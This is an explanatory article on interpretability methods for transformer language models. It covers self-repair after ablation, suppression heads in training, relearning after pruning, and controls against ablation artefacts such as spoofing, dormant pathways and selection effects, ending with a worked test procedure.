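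Calibration explains a different part of self-repair, the release of opposition, because components that restrain overconfident predictions are useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues suggest that some of this overconfidence may come from early heads learning to copy words too readily, since most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text.

McDougall and colleagues also consider an explanation based on tied embeddings, where a model uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. A token's embedding then tends to promote that same token as the next one, which a suppressing head could counteract. But suppressing heads also appear in models without tied embeddings, so tied embeddings can't be the whole explanation. They add that the reason a head first forms may differ from how it helps the finished model.

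Calibration doesn't always lead to self-repair. In some of the small models trained to sort lists in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), one head copied numbers while another suppressed the copying. The suppressing head seemed to adjust the copying head's effect slightly. Because the two heads worked in parallel, ablating the copying head would not change the suppressing head's output, so the suppression would not weaken to compensate.

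These explanations all treat repair as a consequence of something useful in the intact model, but Rushing and Nanda point out that some repair may have no use. An ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would, and training did not prepare the model for them. Calibration is the best-supported explanation for cases where opposing heads push back less, because researchers can see what those heads do on ordinary text. The idea that backup heads come from iterative refinement is more speculative.

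### When a suppressing head acquires its role

McDougall and colleagues proposed testing their account of copying by checking whether suppressing heads form at the same time as copying heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced both kinds of head using saved versions of models from different points in training. It returned to the sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary, where the correct answer is the name that appears once.

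Early in training, Pythia models assign a higher probability to the name repeated in the prompt than to the correct name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranked the correct name higher on only 32% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. Accuracy also fell in all nine of the model's other training runs examined, to an average of 28%.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this preference to a group of copying heads. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the correct name gained 0.18 to 0.80 logits relative to the repeated one in the four models tested. Changing only the name that the heads read at the first mention shifted their support to the new name, so the heads were already copying names at this stage.

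To study suppression, they picked the head in each fully trained model whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead, then traced it back through training. This head suppresses the repeated, incorrect name, whereas GPT-2 small's head 10.7 suppresses the correct one in this task. The table shows the head's development in Pythia-160M. The last column measures how far the head's output points towards the repeated name, so a negative number means suppression.

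| Training step | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Output towards that name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head barely performed this role when the model was at its worst, and came to perform it as the model recovered. In the finished model, replacing the head's output reduced the right name's lead by 2.66 logits, but the right name still ranked ahead on 78% of prompts.

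Training changed what the head computed, as well as how strongly it acted. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 at step 2,000 raised the right name's average lead only from −0.75 to −0.54. Copying the finished head's weights into the early model raised the lead to +0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the finished model. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B, while transplanting eight random heads closed 11% at most.

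The same order appeared in two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained independently, although a different head became the suppressor in each. Replacing that head's output changed the correct name's lead by only about −0.002 in each model at step 1,500, but by −1.93 and −1.51 in the finished models.

This order fits the idea that suppression forms to restrain copying, but it doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could also produce this order. They suggest changing the data, or altering how copying develops during training, to see whether suppression changes too.

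The order also doesn't show when self-repair begins. The suppressing head depends partly on early processing of the repetition. When the researchers replaced the output of Pythia-160M's first MLP with its value on a sentence without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. If the head responds to the repetition and not to the copying heads' output, ablating the copying heads won't weaken the suppression. Ablating them at each saved training step and measuring how the suppressing head responds could settle this.

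### Relearning after pruning

Ablation experiments normally keep the weights fixed. Gong and colleagues did no training, so the backup heads they studied could respond in the first run after the name movers were removed. If training continues after the damage, the network can also learn new ways to perform the function it lost.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned neurons that represented particular concepts, such as people's names, from DistilBERT, a small 2019 language model, and then retrained it. After eight passes through the training data, neurons that responded to names were spread more evenly over the middle and later layers than before. The neurons that responded most strongly to names also tended to have new roles similar to their old ones. This suggests that retraining relied partly on neurons that already responded to related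 concepts.

Suppose $P$ is the model's performance on a task that used the pruned neurons. The overall change has two parts:

$$P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{intact}} = (P_{\text{pruned}} - P_{\text{intact}}) + (P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{pruned}})$$

For example, accuracy might be 90% in the intact model, 70% just after pruning and 88% after retraining. Compensation in the frozen network could have made the initial drop smaller, but regaining the 18 points required changing the weights. Some of that gain could also come from the extra training alone, so the intact model should receive the same training for comparison, as in Baroni's experiment on removing normalisation.

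A neuron that carries a concept after retraining may have already been a backup beforehand. Researchers can test this by ablating the neuron in the pruned model before any retraining. If performance falls further, and the same ablation did little in the intact model, the neuron was already compensating with its original weights. If ablating it lowers performance only after retraining, the model has relearned the concept.

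## Telling compensation from an artefact of the intervention

A neuron that becomes more active after an ablation may be responding to the loss of the ablated component or to the replacement value. The increase may also just be the largest chance rise among thousands of neurons. A few extra runs of the model can usually distinguish these cases.

### Replacement values outside the natural range

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes two ways in which overwriting a component can harm a model: deletion, which removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used, and spoofing, which inserts false information. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output on a text about Paris, later layers may process the prompt as if it mentioned Paris. The replacement may also conflict with what other components have written, giving later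 layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

Spoofing can bias measurements of compensation in either direction. It does extra damage to the output, which makes self-repair look smaller. But later components may also react to the false information, which can look like compensation. In the example, Paris-related neurons would become more active without making up for anything the model had lost.

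To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent improves $a$, starting from the component's average output. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so this method removes as much information as zeroing does. Any extra damage from zeroing must therefore come from spoofing.

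They compared six kinds of replacement on every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about who receives a drink. They considered the counterfactual replacement, which comes from the same sentence with unrelated names, the best of the earlier methods because it changes little besides the information of interest.

| Replacement | Agreement with counterfactual ranking of components | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's (median) |
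|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Value on a random prompt | 0.83 | 18% |
| Average over counterfactual prompts | 0.83 | 32% |
| Average over prompts | 0.83 | 33% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 89% |
| Optimal constant | 0.91 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing its output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, and replacing it with its average did three times as much as the optimal constant. Most of the damage in an ordinary ablation can therefore come from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later components.

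The optimal constant is less suitable for measuring repair because later layers can respond during the gradient descent used to find it, which biases the result towards values they can compensate for most easily. Counterfactual replacements avoid this problem, but they require closely matched prompts and preserve any information the two prompts share.

An average can also be a value that never occurs naturally, such as an average of 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far edited activations strayed from natural ones, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as the baseline. Three common methods, including shifting activations along the difference between two averages, made them stray further than this baseline, even though such edits often change a model's behaviour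 as intended.

If activity rises when the blocked output is replaced with zeros but not when it is replaced with counterfactual values, the rise is probably an artefact. A rise that appears with several kinds of replacement is more credible as compensation, particularly if an unrelated intervention also produces it. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in their true-or-false task by disturbing the models with a change learned without true-or-false labels, and the same later components responded.

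### Interactions with the rest of the model

The importance of a component depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so two reasonable experiments can give very different answers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare damaging a component in a normal run with restoring it in a run on an altered prompt. Let $Y_{cr}$ be the model's output, where $c$ is 1 if the component has its value from the original prompt and 0 if it has its value from the altered one, and $r$ gives the same information for the rest of the model. Then

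$$\text{damage} = Y_{11}-Y_{01}, \qquad \text{restoration} = Y_{10}-Y_{00}$$

and the interaction is the difference between them:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11}-Y_{01}-Y_{10}+Y_{00}$$

For head 9.9, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, restoration raised the right name's lead by 2.575 logits, but damage lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281. The head can supply a large lead on its own, but when every other head is working normally, the model can replace most of what it contributes.

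Redundancy would be expected to produce a negative interaction, but a negative interaction doesn't show which components are redundant with each other. Four of the eight backup name movers had negative interactions with the rest of the model. Ablating the primary name movers changed the importance of three of them (heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) by no more than 0.02 logits. Other backups did become more important. Head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2's went from −0.36 to +0.24, with more than half of that change coming from the loss of its negative effect.

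These results show that the label "backup" covers heads that behave differently. Wang and colleagues selected the eight backups by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, without requiring that each head's total effect had grown. The results are compatible with the near tripling of the eight heads' direct contribution, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used a different kind of ablation.

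An interaction can also be the opposite of compensation. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head name circuit lowered the right name's lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Without the circuit, those heads shifted the output towards the wrong name, so ablating all 144 heads reduced the lead by less (3.68 logits) than ablating the 26 alone (4.75).

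The size of an interaction depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the output between them. If the effects of the two changes add, the interaction is zero.

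When the altered sentence only swapped the two names, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by damage and by restoration gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts reduce interactions but can also hide a mechanism. Both versions of a sentence with swapped names contain a repeated name, so ablations using them largely miss the induction heads that help detect the repetition.

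Interactions like these therefore cannot replace the before-and-after comparison in conditional co-ablation. Even in that comparison, the effect that has grown may be harmful.

### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can make a model behave as intended through a pathway that it doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes the output

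$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output equals the input, which reaches it through the third hidden value. The first hidden value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from a run with input 5, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as in the run with input 5. This happens because the patch turns the difference in the first value between the two runs into a change in the second value, which is always 0 in an ordinary run. Because the outputs match, the researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction normally carries the input.

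Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They wanted to make the model prefer the wrong name by changing its information about which of the two names is repeated. They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which had seemed to play no significant part in the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

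| What they patched | Share of the right name's lead removed by the MLP patch | Share removed by the residual-stream patch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that lead. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero eliminated most of this effect. The weights map at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions to zero, because the layer has 3,072 neurons and the residual stream it writes to has only 768 dimensions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, which is evidence that it reflects something the model uses.

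Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They regard such pathways as facts about how the network represents information and argue that the test can reject good explanations. In the tiny network, patching along the third hidden value gives the correct output of 5, but the patch gives only 1.8 when they remove the part of that direction that the output weights ignore.

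This calculation is weaker than it looks, because Wu and colleagues patch with a vector shorter than unit length. Patching along the whole line through that vector, as Makelov and colleagues define the operation, gives 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5, because the output weights of a network with one output can read only one direction. This network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

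Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch that removed 47% of the lead made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a consistent shift of that size matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may only have found a direction that produces one answer.

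Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide a way to check such results without settling what to call them. For small changes, one can split the change in an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each part alone, and the separate effects sum to what a complete patch would do. A part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. Applied to the MLP in GPT-2 small, this gives

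$$\text{effect of the rest} \approx -8\% - 47\% = -55\%$$

A direction trained to change a network's output can have a larger effect than replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect even beyond what the network produces itself. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way in the final state changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

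When a study of compensation edits a learned direction, the edit itself can put a signal into a dormant pathway, which may then look like a backup switching on. The warning sign is that patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the complete activation that contains it, so researchers should always do both.

### Selection and probes

A researcher who searches many components for the largest rise in activity will find one even if none of them has changed. Suppose 1,000 components show only random measurement noise, with a standard deviation of 5%. The largest apparent rise among them will be about 16% on average. If the researcher measures that same component again on new prompts, its expected rise is zero.

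*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual significance threshold.

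A correction for the number of tests removes this kind of false result. Choosing the components before looking at their responses also helps. Ahmad and colleagues picked theirs from the models' weights, fixed the list before testing any doses and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. They counted 68 components as responding, not including six that narrowly missed the cutoff.

Probes need a further control because they can succeed even when the network has learned nothing relevant. In the randomised BERT, a simple probe could still predict the sentiment of a review to some extent. Random weights scramble the words of a prompt but don't erase them, so a probe can still detect them. A probe for bears could therefore respond to "Do not mention bears" in a network that can't follow instructions.

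To test for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the readings. If the reading rises as much in the random copy, the words of the prompt are enough to explain the rise. If it rises more in the trained network, randomising only some of the layers can show where the difference comes from. Even a much larger rise shows only that training affected what the probe detects.

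### A test procedure

These controls work best in order, because the early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

The researcher should first check that the ablation could have reached the component whose activity rose, given its layer and position. Components that the ablation can't reach are useful controls, because any change in them points to an error. Ahmad and colleagues included some in their statistical tests. A component that passes this check may still not have responded to the ablation.

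The researcher can also vary the strength of the intervention, such as by mixing the component's normal output with its replacement in different proportions. If activity elsewhere rises only at extreme values, it is probably a response to unnatural activations. A steady rise within the natural range is probably a response to the signal, although rescaling and released opposition can produce the same pattern. The researcher can then remove progressively more of the primary components. Gong and colleagues did this with the name movers and found that the backups responded more strongly after each removal, while matched random heads hardly changed.

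The third check is to repeat the ablation with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value from the intact run. If the rise disappears, it came from rescaling. If some of it remains, the component's input must have changed in some other way.

Matched random ablations then test whether the response is specific to the original ablation. The researcher ablates other components at a similar depth that disturb the residual stream and damage the output by about as much. If the suspected backup responds just as strongly, it is responding to disturbance in general. A larger response to the original ablation suggests a specific connection, as Gong and colleagues found for the name movers. The controls should not share the primary component's function, because a real backup might respond to losing them too.

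The researcher should then repeat the measurements on prompts that weren't used to choose the component. If the rise disappears, it was probably noise. If it only shrinks, it may be real but overestimated, because selecting the largest rises favours components whose measurement errors happened to be positive.

None of these checks shows whether the rise supports the output. To find out, the researcher ablates the primary component again, holds the component whose activity rose at the value it had in the intact network, and lets all later components respond. If the output gets worse, the rise had been supporting it. If the output doesn't change, the rise had no detectable effect on it. If the output improves, the rise had been adding to the damage.

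This last test can also mislead, because holding a component at an old value is itself an intervention and may disturb later layers. It therefore needs a comparison with matched components. In GPT-2 small, holding eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27 logits, with a wide spread, while holding the eight whose importance had grown most caused a loss of 0.90. The test can also miss real compensation, because another component may make up for the one being held. Holding several of the increased components at once makes this less likely.

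A component can be important after an ablation without contributing to repair, because it may have been important already and not have changed what it does. Gong and colleagues chose eight heads solely for their large effects after the name movers were removed. Holding these heads at their intact values caused a drop of only 0.03 logits.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher replaces a head in layer 14 with its average output, and a feature in layer 20 rises 30%, from 2.00 to 2.60. The feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalised stream. The ablation has shrunk the stream at that point to 88% of its former length.

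If nothing but the divisor had changed, the feature would have risen by

$$\frac{1}{0.88}-1 \approx 0.14$$

or 14%. Rescaling multiplies the feature, so one should divide by its effect instead of subtracting it:

$$\frac{1.30}{1/0.88} = 1.30\times0.88 \approx 1.14$$

A further rise of about 14% therefore needs another explanation. The researcher carries this remainder through the other checks:

| Check | Result |
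|---|---|
| Could the ablation reach the feature? | Yes: layer 20 follows layer 14, and both are at the same position; earlier layers don't change |
| Strength | The feature rises 15% at half strength and 30% at full strength; a counterfactual replacement gives 28% |
| Normalisation fixed | The rise falls to 14%, from 2.00 to 2.29 |
| Matched random heads ablated, normalisation fixed | The feature rises 4% on average |
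| New prompts, normalisation fixed | The feature rises 11%, compared with 4% after the matched ablations |
| Feature held at its intact value, normalisation fixed | The answer's logit falls by a further 0.08 |

On new prompts, the specific part of the rise is about 7 percentage points, less than a quarter of the original 30%. The ablated head may have been directly suppressing the feature, so that removing it raised the feature, or components between the head and the feature may have started to promote it more. Holding those components at the outputs they had before the ablation would distinguish the two explanations.

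The last row shows that the rise matters to the output. Suppose that, with normalisation fixed, the head's direct effect was 1.00 logit but ablating it lowered the answer's logit by only 0.60. Self-repair is then 0.40 logits. Holding the feature fixed lowers the logit by another 0.08, about a fifth of the repair. If holding matched features fixed lowers it by only 0.01 on average, this is good evidence that the feature supports the answer. If the loss were zero, the 11% rise would still be real, but the researcher couldn't call it compensation for this output.

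Researchers should rerun the model with normalisation fixed rather than rely on the 14% calculation, because many features aren't linear. Suppose a neuron subtracts a threshold of 5 from a reading of 10, giving an activity of 5. The same rescaling increases the reading to 11.4 and the activity to 6.4, a rise of 28%. Rescaling alone would then explain nearly all of the original 30%.

If normalisation isn't fixed during the last test, the researcher has to choose how much of the original feature's rise to undo. Holding the feature at 2.00 removes the entire rise, including the part due to rescaling, while holding it at 2.27, the value that rescaling alone would give, removes only the part that rescaling doesn't explain.

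### Applying the procedure to a ban

One claim is that telling a model not to mention white bears makes its bear representation more active. The evidence is that Ramnauth and Scassellati found a higher probe reading when the prompt banned the concept than when the concept was absent. Only some of the checks apply here, because the experiment changed the prompt and did not remove a component.

The first check still applies, because a difference between the two conditions before the ban begins would reveal an error. But it can't separate the effect of forbidding bears from the effect of reading the word "bear", because both begin at the same place.

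There is no obvious way to vary the strength of a ban. "Try not to mention white bears" may be weaker than "Never mention white bears", but the words differ, and nobody knows how much weaker it is. Researchers could vary the strength measurably by gradually blocking later tokens from attending to the ban, but this would weaken the effect of the concept's name along with that of the prohibition.

Fixing normalisation works only partly when the intervention is a ban added to the prompt. The method requires each position in one run to have a counterpart in the other, and adding a ban changes the prompt's length. Two prompts of equal length, followed by the same supplied text, would make the positions match. But the choice of which run's divisors to use would still be arbitrary, because neither prompt is an intact version of the other. Rescaling is also a less likely explanation for Ramnauth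 and Scassellati's result, because their probes read the residual stream before the next normalisation.

A prompt that forbids a concept ablates nothing, so it has no direct equivalent of a matched random ablation. The nearest substitute is a matched prompt that names the concept in the same place without forbidding it. The random-weight network is a useful second control, because if the probe's reading also rises there, neither obedience nor suppression is needed to explain the rise.

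The check of testing on new prompts applies fully here. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested their probes on separate examples, but they reported results from the layers where the ban had raised the probe readings most. Chance is unlikely to explain those rises, which were as large as 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selection is a bigger concern for the individual attention heads they picked from about a thousand. Choosing the heads using some concepts and measuring them on others would show which increases are reliable.

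The last test needs the most adaptation because there is no intact value to restore. Researchers would instead have to hold the bear representation at its level under the matched mention. As in the experiment in which Claude had to avoid naming a country, more slips would mean the extra activity had been helping the model obey, and fewer would mean it had been pushing the model towards the forbidden word. However, that experiment removed the country's representation completely rather than restoring it to the level of an ordinary mention.

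Such a test would also have to avoid activating a dormant pathway, which could happen if researchers edit along a direction learned by a probe. That direction separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, but the model may not use it to produce or avoid the word. As a check, researchers could replace the whole activation at the same positions with the one from the matched mention. If editing the probe's direction changes the output more than this replacement does, the excess is not evidence of how the model handles the ban.
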